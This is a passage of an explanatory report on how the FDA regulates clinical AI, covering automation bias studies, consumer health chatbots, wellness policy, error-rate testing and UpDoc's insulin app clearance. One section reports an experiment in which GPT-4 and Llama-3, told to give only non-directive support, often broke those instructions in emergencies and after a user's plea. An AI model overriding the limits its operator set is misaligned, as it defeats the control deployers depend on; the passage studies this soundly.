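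Some errors that look like automation bias would have happened anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o ran in all of them, but the doctors saw its suggestions in about half. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of the consultations where they could see it and 38.8% of those where they could not. The difference of 17 points could be due to chance in a study of this size.

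The assistant also helped overall. Doctors listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The unaided doctors had no reference material, so the gain in an ordinary clinic would probably be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Evidence from real care is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classification program could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and they did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers conclude that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly agreed with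 the physicians, and the comparison does not show what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

### Do explanations and warnings help?

Criterion 4 assumes that professionals will rely less on software if they can see the reasons for its output. The research only partly supports this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to check, which supports the FDA's approach. But it also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A persuasive explanation may do more harm than good if the reader cannot quickly test it. A link that opens quickly is probably more useful than a page on how the maker developed the algorithm.

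Warnings about a specific answer seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design of the trial in Pakistan with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The researchers tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one raised the scores.

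The traffic light may also perform worse outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the other models had a fair chance of noticing them, but models may share the errors they make on their own. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time on average but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited, which suggests that agreement between models is weak evidence that either has good reasons.

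### Harmful replies per thousand

Suppose 2% of draft replies would harm the patient if sent unchanged, and clinicians miss the problem in 70% of those. Of 1,000 drafts, 20 would be harmful, and clinicians would correct six and send 14. Both rates are illustrative but plausible. Doctors in the Boston study judged that 7.7% of unedited GPT-4 drafts risked severe harm or death, and newer models should do better. In the mammogram experiment, readers given a wrong suggestion were wrong 55% to 80% of the time, depending on experience.

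Other combinations, all equally hypothetical, show how the two rates interact:

| Harmful drafts per 1,000 | Share that clinicians miss | Harmful replies sent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70% | 14 |
| 20 | 40% | 8 |
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 |

The second and third rows show that a model that writes half as many harmful drafts could still lead to slightly more harm if clinicians came to trust it and stopped reading closely. The last row has the fewest harmful replies, even though it has no effective checking. Criterion 4 concerns the middle column, and none of the four criteria limits the first.

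The calculation also assumes that clinicians use every draft. At Stanford in 2023 they started from only 20% of them, which would reduce the 14 harmful replies per 1,000 to about three if clinicians discarded good and bad drafts equally often. Clinicians also send harmful replies without the software, so it isn't responsible for all 14. The tool adds four harmful replies per 1,000 if clinicians would have sent ten on their own, and prevents six if they would have sent 20.

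### Intended to enable

A maker has a good legal answer to these experiments, because the statutory test depends on what the maker intends the software to enable, not on what busy clinicians do with it. If the software shows its inputs, links its sources and flags missing data, clinicians can review the basis of the advice, and skipping that review is a choice about medical practice.

A fair assessment would also compare clinicians who use these tools with clinicians as they practise now, who make mistakes too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people in the US each year. If the FDA regulated every tool whose users sometimes miss its mistakes, it could delay some tools that would reduce that number.

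The FDA already considers some of the conditions in which people work, such as the time pressure of urgent decisions. Its rule on those decisions is not written for an ordinary inbox, but a clinician with 60 messages to answer before going home may have no more time to review the basis of a draft than one making an urgent decision. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, but doesn't explain how much automation is too much.

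A company's advertising could weaken its case if it promotes a tool for saving time and clinicians can save that time only by not checking the output. The advertising would then be evidence that the company intends clinicians to rely on the output. Time savings need not depend on skipping checks, since Scout's users were faster in its trial even though the researchers had asked them to verify their work. The case for reply tools is weaker, because clinicians in the early trials at Stanford and UC San Diego saved no significant time even without a thorough check.

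In the guidance, the FDA also briefly notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to evaluate whether their product meets Criterion 4. It does not describe the test or set a passing score. A maker could put errors into a sample of drafts, as the researchers did, and count how many clinicians send them on. If most did, the maker would know that its links and disclosures were not working, and would find it harder to argue that it did not intend clinicians to rely on the drafts. Since the FDA only suggests testing, a maker can avoid that problem by not testing.

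## What changes when the model answers the patient directly?

Suppose the patient on warfarin sends her question about ibuprofen, which ends by mentioning dark stools, to a chatbot instead of her doctor. The answer arrives in seconds, and no nurse or doctor reads it first.

The FDA's January 2026 guidance states that software functions that support or provide recommendations to patients or caregivers meet the definition of a device. Software that warns a doctor about taking warfarin with ibuprofen can be Non-Device CDS, but software that gives the patient the same warning cannot, even if it lists several options and links to the drug label, because Criteria 3 and 4 both require the user to be a health care professional. The FDA's enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation doesn't cover the patient's version either, because it also requires the user to be a health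 care professional.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, up from the 230 million OpenAI reported in January. Yet most chatbots have never gone through premarket review.

### Intended use and disclaimers

A product that fails the four criteria loses an exemption, but it is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The FDA's sentence about patients leaves out this condition, presumably because the agency had in mind software built to give medical recommendations. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that the four criteria don't apply because it built the program for conversation on any subject.

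Makers support this position with disclaimers. OpenAI's January 2026 announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Its executives repeated this in July, when the company opened the product to all adult users in the United States. Companies can instead accept that their software is a device and seek clearance, as UpDoc did.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the Harvard centre, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argue that ChatGPT Health is a medical device despite its disclaimer. They note that the FDA can consider what a company knows about how customers actually use its product. Many people will predictably ask about a lingering cough to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI has not built in restrictions to stop them, Martin and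 Peile treat that as a deliberate design choice, and so as evidence that OpenAI intends this use.

This goes too far as a general rule, because a company can know about a use without wanting it, and few products block every misuse. But OpenAI trains its models for health conversations and works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic cases and define what a good answer should contain. It also advertises that its newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. These are better evidence of intended use than the lack of a restriction on medical questions.

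The FDA's rules also give companies a reason to avoid safety testing. A company that tests how its chatbot handles emergencies and publishes the results creates some evidence that it intends people to use the chatbot in emergencies. A company that only adds a disclaimer creates less of this evidence, although its product is probably more dangerous.

### Products that read the user's records

A general chatbot's only information about a patient is what the user types. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*, however, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare on 11 January, and users can connect their medical records and wellness data to either one. Epic's Ask Emmie also draws on patients' records. A hospital's involvement does not bring Ask Emmie within the exemption if the recommendation goes straight to the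 patient.

OpenAI released its product widely on 23 July as Health in ChatGPT. It can draw on Apple Health and on records from the primary care company One Medical, the laboratory testing company Function Health, and hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health. Free users get GPT-5.5 Instant, and paying users can get GPT-5.6 Sol. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using connected records in an answer.

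Taken as separate functions, the uses that OpenAI describes could differ in legal status:

| Use that OpenAI describes | Probable status, judged by the use alone |
|---|---|
| Suggests a brisk walk after a missed workout | Not a device, because it encourages a healthy lifestyle |
| Explains the terms in a visit note in plain language | Unclear, but hard to call a recommendation |
| Explains how laboratory results have changed | Device if it draws a conclusion about disease |
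| Helps a user weigh the options a doctor discussed | Device if the options are treatments and it recommends one |
| Recognises when a user may need urgent care | Device, because it assesses symptoms and directs the patient |

OpenAI could answer that the last three only help patients understand a doctor's care and know when to seek it. That fairly describes many conversations, but it is less convincing when a user has no doctor or when ChatGPT is the first to interpret a result.

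OpenAI first gave health conversations a separate space within ChatGPT. It found that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in the product, so it now lets ChatGPT use the connected records in any conversation. This is convenient for someone planning meals around an allergy, but it removes the simplest boundary a regulator could have drawn, between a health product and a general one.

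### The wellness policy

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), revised on the same day as the decision support guidance, goes beyond Congress's exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software and covers some products that mention disease. If a product poses a low risk and its maker intends it only for general wellness, the agency does not intend to examine whether it is a device, or to enforce device requirements if it is.

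Claims about weight, fitness, sleep and stress qualify. So does a claim that physical activity "may help reduce the risk of" high blood pressure, because doctors widely accept the connection. A claim to treat obesity or an anxiety disorder does not qualify.

In the January revision, the FDA also lists features that take a product outside the policy, whether they appear in its labelling, advertising, user interface or functionality. They include:

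- references to specific diseases or diagnostic thresholds;
- prompts that recommend a specific clinical action;
- treatment guidance meant to inform or direct medical management;
- claims that the product is clinically accurate.

A chatbot that discusses any disease a user names would often fail this test, whatever its disclaimer. But the list follows a passage about products that use sensors to estimate measurements such as blood pressure, and the FDA may have meant it only for those. If the list applied more widely, it would contradict the FDA's own examples, which include software that teaches relaxation skills to help people live with migraine. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns of new questions and ambiguities in the revised policy.

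The low-risk condition also fits a chatbot badly. The FDA asks whether a product is invasive, is implanted, or involves an intervention or technology that may be unsafe without regulatory controls. Its examples of products that fail are all physical, such as tanning lamps, implants, skin lasers and electrical stimulation of the brain. A chatbot can do harm only through what people do after reading its answers. The FDA mentions neither chatbots nor bad advice in the policy.

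The policy can therefore cover advice about sleep or exercise, but it is a poor basis for answering the patient on warfarin. For sensor products, the FDA permits a notice that a professional evaluation may be helpful, as long as the notice does not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. Under the same limits, a chatbot could tell her that she might benefit from seeing a doctor, but not that she may be bleeding and should not wait.

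### What the FDA has said and done

Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, discussed chatbots on Fox Business the day the agency issued both guidance documents. According to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*, he spoke of software "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google" and said "we're not going to outrun that lion". He said the agency would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reports that he also proposed to "let the market decide" when companies don't claim a product is medical grade.

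These remarks explain the FDA's inaction better than either document does, but they are not legal policy. Makary did not say when providing information becomes giving a recommendation, and the patient on warfarin is asking for a recommendation. He was stricter about wearables. *FDA Says Many Fitness Wearables, AI Tools Exempt From Regulation* quotes him as not wanting "people changing their medicines" because of an estimate from a screening tool. A patient who asks a chatbot whether to take ibuprofen with warfarin is also deciding about her medicines.

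According to the same report, the FDA warned Whoop, a wearables company, in 2025 for marketing blood pressure monitoring without authorisation. In its January 2026 wellness policy, the agency then listed a wristband that estimates blood pressure as an example of an acceptable product, if its maker has validated the readings and does not imply a medical use. The Whoop dispute concerned one measurement and the claims around it, whereas with a chatbot the agency has no single claim to challenge. Martin and Peile wrote in May 2026 that the FDA was leaving health chatbots unregulated.

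That could change without a new law. By August 2026 the FDA had a new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, and that month it asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reported that the agency was looking more closely at generative AI as consumer tools spread. In its discussion paper, the agency treats software as riskier the more directive it is.

### The warfarin message in a chat window

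A general chatbot may have less information about this patient than the hospital's reply tool does, because it has only what she tells it. If she asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee without mentioning that she takes warfarin, the chatbot might give an answer that is correct for the question she typed but dangerous for her.

Connecting her records could prevent this, which is the best safety argument for products like Health in ChatGPT. But OpenAI warns that a medication may stay in the records after the user has stopped taking it. A warfarin prescription from another hospital may also be missing, as with the reply tool.

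A chatbot can ask the patient what other medicines she takes and whether she has felt faint, whereas a drafted reply is based on a single message. OpenAI says its newer models are better at asking for missing context. A chatbot also answers immediately, at any hour. A portal message sent on Friday evening might wait until Monday, and with a possible stomach bleed, that delay could do more harm than a mediocre answer.

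The three drafts from the hospital example would also work differently if the model answered the patient directly. The offer of an appointment would become a suggestion that she arrange one herself. She would get the general information about painkillers and dark stools without anyone deciding which part applies to her. The specific instruction to stay off ibuprofen and go to an emergency department today is the most useful of the three and the most clearly meant to direct a patient's care.

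In the hospital, a nurse could notice that the draft dealt with the knee and ignored the stools. At home, only the patient can catch that omission, and she mentioned the stools last because she did not think they mattered. A link to a drug label would not show her that the answer had missed a sign of bleeding.

### Can a model stay within limits when told to?

A maker might try to keep its model from being classed as a medical device by instructing it to give only general information. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested a similar instruction on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from May and October 2024.

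The researchers told each model that it was a decision support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. It could therefore only support or provide recommendations to a health professional, and could not replace or direct the professional's judgement. They also warned that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in an urgent case.

Each model then received three requests in each of five specialties: cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. The first was for advice on preventive care, and the second was for advice on an emergency (cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose). The third was a plea from a user claiming to be an intern who didn't know what to do. The researchers ran each set five times, which gave 25 answers per model to each type of request. They then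 repeated the experiment with a longer prompt containing 48 examples copied from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

| Request | GPT-4: answers that broke the rules | Llama-3: answers that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, either prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency, either prompt | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an intern, short prompt | 80% | 36% |
| Plea from an intern, long prompt | 68% | 76% |

The preventive care figures are for final answers. Four times with the short prompt, Llama-3 started to break the rules and then replaced its text with a refusal.

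Adding the examples made no difference to the overall rates in emergencies. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 did slightly better with the examples and Llama-3 did much worse. The 2024 preprint by Weissman and colleagues reports only the short prompt and only the May versions, so the longer prompt was probably tested on the October versions. The differences may therefore come from the change in model version rather than the prompt. With 25 answers per figure, chance could also explain part of the change.

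Weissman and colleagues judged every suggestion clinically appropriate, which is hard to reconcile with their list of selected recommendations. In that list, Llama-3 suggested aspirin for a stroke, a severe allergic reaction and an opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat allergic reactions or overdoses, and it can be dangerous in a stroke until a scan has ruled out bleeding. The other suggestions on the list are more sensible, such as calling emergency services, giving naloxone for the overdose or epinephrine for the allergic reaction.

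Both models are now old, and the researchers tried only two ways of writing the prompt. A model that followed the rules perfectly could also be worse for the person asking, because someone standing beside a friend who has stopped breathing needs to be told what to do. Weissman and colleagues point out that ordinary bystanders are expected to give naloxone or start resuscitation, but software that tells them to do so gives the kind of output that the FDA regulates. The FDA has no separate category for software that advises a bystander.

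The two rules assume a professional reader. If a maker intends its software's recommendations for patients, restrained wording will not make the software exempt, so the experiment does not help decide whether such software is exempt.

### How reliable are the answers?

In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, says that the latest GPT-5 models recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should, and avoid unnecessary referrals 99% of the time.

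The practical effect of those rates would depend on how many users have an emergency. The table applies a rate of exactly 99% in both directions to a million users. The shares in the first column are hypothetical.

| Share of users with an emergency | Emergencies missed | Users sent to emergency care needlessly | Share of referrals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 9,990 | 9% |
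| 1 in 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 92% |

If emergencies are rare, even this very accurate chatbot sends about ten people to hospital needlessly for each person who needs to go. That may be acceptable given how few emergencies it misses, but people who have had one false alarm may ignore the next warning, and people without insurance may pay a lot for an unnecessary visit.

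The 99% figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and its physicians wrote the scenarios. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician at the company, told reporters that tests must include questions that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified", which is the right aim. But a physician writing a scenario knows which fact matters and decides how to include it. A real patient may leave out the dark stools or stop reading after the sentence about ibuprofen, and a test of the model alone measures neither.

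Other evidence is less favourable. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, describe NOHARM, a study by researchers at Stanford, Harvard's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco. It compared models' advice on 100 clinical cases with a benchmark developed by 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists or subspecialists. The share of advice that could cause severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5, the best model, to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, the worst.

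GPT-5.5 can have a rate of 8.9% on NOHARM while OpenAI's models score 99% on emergencies because the two evaluations measure different things. A model may send every heart attack patient to hospital and still recommend the wrong test for a less urgent problem. NOHARM also measures potential harm on cases the researchers selected, so 8.9% is not the proportion of ChatGPT users who come to harm. Klaus and MacCarthy blur this distinction when they apply the rate to the public's questions.

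The patient safety organisation ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. The ranking is based on the judgement of engineers, clinicians and safety analysts, not on a count of injuries. Fierce Healthcare cites findings in *Nature Medicine* and the *BMJ* that chatbots sometimes give inaccurate, inconsistent or dangerous medical advice.

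It also describes a lawsuit by a man in Florida who alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment in 2025 for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. He wants the court to stop ChatGPT Health from operating until independent evaluators find it safe. The court has not yet tested his account, but the false reassurance he alleges is also the main danger for the patient on warfarin.

### Information, advice and access

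Critics object that a disclaimer lets a company profit from a use it officially disowns. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the public increasingly relies on general-purpose models for health decisions, even though the models carry disclaimers against this use. Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues (2025), in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck*, apply the argument to mental health, where chatbots often imitate a therapist. They want regulators to look at what such a chatbot does, whatever its maker calls it.

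Defenders reply that people have always looked up their symptoms. If answering a question about ibuprofen makes ChatGPT a device, it is unclear why a search engine or a home medical encyclopaedia isn't one too. Makary had this comparison in mind when he grouped ChatGPT with Google. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes a related point in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), asking the FDA not to use the word "device" for software functions that fall outside the statutory definition.

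A chatbot is comparable to a book when it answers general questions, since an encyclopaedia can also explain that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin. The comparison is weaker when the software reads a particular person's laboratory results and tells her what they mean for her, which no book does. In other contexts, the FDA already distinguishes reference information from the analysis of a patient's data. Martin and Peile add that people are likely to see an answer based on their own records as an accurate application of medical knowledge, but would not see a page on WebMD that way.

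Access to care is the stronger argument for leaving chatbots alone. Alexander points out that the average doctor's appointment in the United States lasts less than 15 minutes and that many people cannot get timely care. Pearl (2026), in *Federal action could unlock AI's power for millions of patients*, also sees great potential in these tools, which an estimated 67 million Americans use for health questions. For many of them, the realistic alternative is a web search or nothing, so a specialist's answers are the wrong standard for judging a chatbot's. The FDA says in its January 2026 guidance that it supports more access to decision support for patients, as long as the software is safe and effective.

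But the people with the least access to a doctor are also the least likely to have someone catch a wrong answer. Martin and Peile argue that disadvantaged users are more likely to phrase questions in ways that lead to errors, and have a financial reason to believe an answer that saves them a visit. Whether chatbots help this group overall depends on how often they prompt people to seek care and how often they dissuade them from it. OpenAI's figures do not settle this, because they count the model's recommendations without measuring what people would have done otherwise.

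Requiring full premarket review of every general chatbot would be a poor remedy. The FDA authorises devices for stated uses, and a company that faced review for every medical answer might make its chatbot refuse medical questions. The patient on warfarin would then lose the warning along with the bad advice. A narrower approach would leave general questions alone and apply device requirements where a maker connects a person's records and encourages her to use the answers in treatment decisions. The FDA could do this under its existing definition of intended use, but it would still have to decide how to handle products like ChatGPT, where one conversation can move from a recipe to a blood test.

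## How does the FDA review software that will sometimes be wrong?

A company that accepts its software is a device usually has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. The FDA does not expect the software to be error-free. Blood tests, scans and doctors all miss some diseases and report others that are not there, so a ban on errors would keep nearly every diagnostic device off the market.

For premarket approval and De Novo requests, the FDA requires reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Under its regulations, a device is safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. A device can meet both definitions even if it fails some patients.

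In a 510(k) notification, the maker compares a new device with a predicate, which is a legally marketed device. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The maker does not have to show from scratch that the benefits outweigh the risks, so a new product can be about as fallible as its predicate.

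### A device that misses one case in eight

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. No doctor has to interpret the images. It reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient does not and should be screened again in 12 months.

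The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. According to the FDA's announcement, the software correctly identified 87.4% of the people who had the condition (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89.5% of those who did not (its specificity).

Suppose 1,000 patients take the test and 200 have more than mild retinopathy. The software would find about 175 of them, miss 25, and needlessly refer about 84 of the other 800 to a specialist. A missed patient could lose a year before the next screening, while a needless referral leads to an unnecessary eye examination. The FDA also noted that about half of people with diabetes do not see an eye doctor every year. For them, a test at the family doctor's surgery that misses one case in eight is much better than no test.

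The FDA could count and weigh these things because the software gives one of two results, specialists had established the correct result for each patient, and the consequences of each kind of error are fairly well known.

### Why free text is harder to judge

A model that answers the patient on warfarin can write almost anything, so nobody can list its possible outputs in advance and test each one. Its inputs are just as varied, and the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2024) calls it unreasonable to evaluate such a model on every conceivable input.

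There is often no single right answer to compare the output with, either. In the Boston study, the oncologists' unaided replies agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. A model's reply could closely match one doctor's and differ from another's, so its score would depend partly on which doctor's reply the test used.

A language model's replies also vary from run to run, so a score based on one run of each case may change when the test is repeated. IDx-DR largely avoids this problem because it should give the same result each time it analyses the same photograph.

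Makers can reduce these difficulties by restricting what the software accepts and produces. If a model has to sort each message into "emergency", "same day" or "routine", its sensitivity for emergencies can be measured like that of any other test. But a hospital that buys a tool to write replies needs more than three categories. The FDA expects its current methods, such as those it uses for software that detects disease on scans, to remain useful for some generative products, with additional evidence. For more open-ended products, it thinks existing numerical measures may be incomplete and that it may need qualitative methods as well.

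The FDA also wants more detail about how such a product works. A maker may have to describe the product's built-in prompts, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words, and how the underlying foundation model was trained. The maker may know little about that training.

Generative software may also have trouble with the 510(k) comparison. The FDA thought a generative device would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness than a predicate without generative AI, even if both had the same intended use, because generative output is less certain. Such a device would then need a De Novo request or premarket approval, with more evidence of its own.

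### What the FDA's advisers recommended

The FDA put these problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 20 and 21 November 2024, at the committee's first meeting (FDA, *Summary Minutes for Day 1*, 2024). The members heard from the agency, companies, academics, health professionals and patients. Their advice is in the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024).

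The committee kept sensitivity and specificity for products that diagnose, but it wanted makers of generative devices to report much else before sale:

- how often the software makes errors and hallucinates, and how severe the errors are;
- how consistent its results are when the test is repeated;
- how it performs in different populations and care settings;
- how it handles unusual cases and deliberate attempts to make it fail.

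Severity is probably the most useful of these for a reply tool. A single accuracy score would count a draft that gets a clinic's opening hours wrong the same as one that overlooks a bleed. But expert reviewers would have to grade the severity of each error, which would slow the test and add their disagreements to the result.

The committee did not say how many errors are too many. It advised that riskier devices should need more evidence, which was already the FDA's approach. It also advised that plans for monitoring a device after sale matter more when little is known about its foundation model. The FDA has since asked for comments on other methods, including competency tests like those doctors take.

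The members also said it was essential to keep a trained human in the loop. They recognised that fluent, human-like text could make people rely on the software too much, and they wanted makers to monitor how people work with it after sale, including whether professionals correct its errors. This monitoring is sensible, given the experiments on automation bias. The committee also discussed an interim period of limited use before a wide release, which would give a maker a chance to measure how people work with the software.

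### How many clean cases are enough?

If doctors review a model's answers to *n* cases and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be above zero. When that rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper confidence limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is very close to 3/*n* for small rates.

| Cases with no serious error | The true rate is probably below |
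|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The Boston study used 100 invented patients, which was enough to reveal a problem with GPT-4's unedited drafts. If a newer model had produced 100 safe drafts for the same patients, the researchers could have concluded only that its rate of dangerous drafts was probably below 3%.

A maker that wants to show a serious error rate below 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000 cases with no serious errors. If the reviewers find one serious error, the maker needs about 4,700 cases to support the same claim, and if they find two, about 6,300. Reviewing 3,000 answers at five minutes each would take one doctor 250 hours, and a careful test would use at least two doctors per answer.

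The software also has to be much safer than the limit to have a fair chance of passing. A model that makes a serious error once in 2,000 cases has half the error rate allowed by the limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it would complete 3,000 cases without one only 22% of the time. At one error in 10,000 cases, the chance rises to 74%.

The test cases must be independent. Asking the same 100 questions 30 times each gives 3,000 answers, which help measure how much the replies vary but provide little evidence about other questions. The cases must also resemble the messages patients send, which tidy questions written by doctors may not.

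Rare cases are the hardest to test. If 1% of messages describe an emergency, a test of 3,000 ordinary messages will contain about 30 of them. If the software makes no errors in that test, the result shows only that its error rate is below about 10% for emergencies, compared with 0.1% for messages in general. The maker can fix this by adding more emergencies to the test, but it has to find or write them.

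The FDA has set no general error limit of 1 in 1,000, and no single limit would suit every product. An error rate of 1 in 500 might be acceptable if a tool helps people who would otherwise get no advice, or if doctors make the same mistakes more often. The number of users also matters. If 300 million people a week each asked ChatGPT one health question and one answer in 1,000 was seriously wrong, that would be 300,000 seriously wrong answers a week.

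### UpDoc and the insulin dose

UpDoc, a California company, makes an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Too little insulin leaves a patient's blood sugar high, and too much can lower it until the patient loses consciousness. Doctors usually start with a cautious dose and adjust it over several weeks, which takes repeated calls or visits. The app adjusts the dose between appointments.

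The FDA received the company's 510(k) notification, K253281, on 29 September 2025 and cleared the product on 23 December. The company did not announce this until 25 June 2026, when UpDoc (2026) called it the first software as a medical device to use "patient-facing large language models". The clearance summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its letter to the company, explains how the app works:

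1. A clinician prescribes the app and enters a treatment plan on a website. The plan sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target for blood sugar, the rules for changing the dose, and what to do about high or low readings and symptoms.
2. The patient reports blood sugar, insulin taken, meals and symptoms by typing, chatting or speaking. The app can also take readings from a connected glucose meter or monitor.
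3. Software in the cloud calculates the next dose from the clinician's rules.
4. The patient receives the new instruction.

According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* (2026), the language model talks with the patient, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the same entries always lead to the same instruction. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, the dose can change by no more than 20% at a time. The clinician also sets how often the dose can rise, from every three days to every ten. It can fall daily, but repeated decreases prompt the clinician to review the case.

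UpDoc also does not interpret symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan does not mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. A patient who told UpDoc about dark stools would therefore get the right advice, if the language model recognised the remark as a symptom and recorded it.

The predicate was d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin dose calculator. Patients type in their readings, and d-Nav works out the next dose from a plan that a clinician has set up. The main differences the applicant listed were voice and chat, symptom recording, and the lock. The FDA classifies both products as drug dose calculators, under a regulation originally written for lung function calculators.

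UpDoc did no clinical testing for the clearance. It submitted results of software and cybersecurity tests, and studies in which patients and clinicians similar to the intended users carried out the critical tasks. FDA reviewers conclude in the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* that the studies show people can operate the app safely. They also accept the software documentation, which followed the FDA's requirements for software of "major" concern because a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm.

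The founders had run a randomised trial at Stanford of a voice system for managing insulin, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), a regulatory consultancy's account of the case. That trial finished in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, and the clearance did not rely on it. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* repeats a figure that only 1.6% of 691 cleared AI devices cited data from a randomised trial.

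This evidence seems reasonable for the dose calculation because fixed rules are predictable, engineers can test them thoroughly, and d-Nav already did much the same thing. The conversation is harder to assess because the FDA's public documents do not name a language model or report how often the software records a patient's words wrongly. Innolitics notes that in 2024 the company was reported to be using several models, including GPT-4, and argues that the greatest risk from the language model is now that it extracts the wrong facts.

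Suppose a patient says that her blood sugar before breakfast was 70 and the app records 170. With a typical target of 80 to 130, the true reading would call for less insulin, but the recorded one would call for more. The 20% limit and the use of several readings would reduce the harm from one mistake, and asking her to confirm the number would catch many mistakes. But if the software misrecorded one entry in 1,000 and a patient made one entry a day, about three patients in ten would have at least one wrong entry in a year. Showing that the error rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 test entries with no mistakes. That test is feasible because each entry has a right answer.

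The FDA cleared UpDoc's software to give insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes under a clinician's plan. The company's announcement goes further, describing AI agents that adjust medications, help order laboratory tests and deliver care that once required a licensed clinician. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) cautions that later clearances will depend on what each product does and how safe and effective it is. Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health are among the first to deploy the platform, and Cleveland Clinic's chief digital officer called the clearance an important factor in its decision, according to IntuitionLabs.

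### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

In September 2026 Grace Davis Jamison, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but had not yet authorised one that used generative AI. This appears to contradict UpDoc's announcement three months earlier. The article quotes UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praising the FDA's August discussion paper, but does not mention the apparent contradiction.

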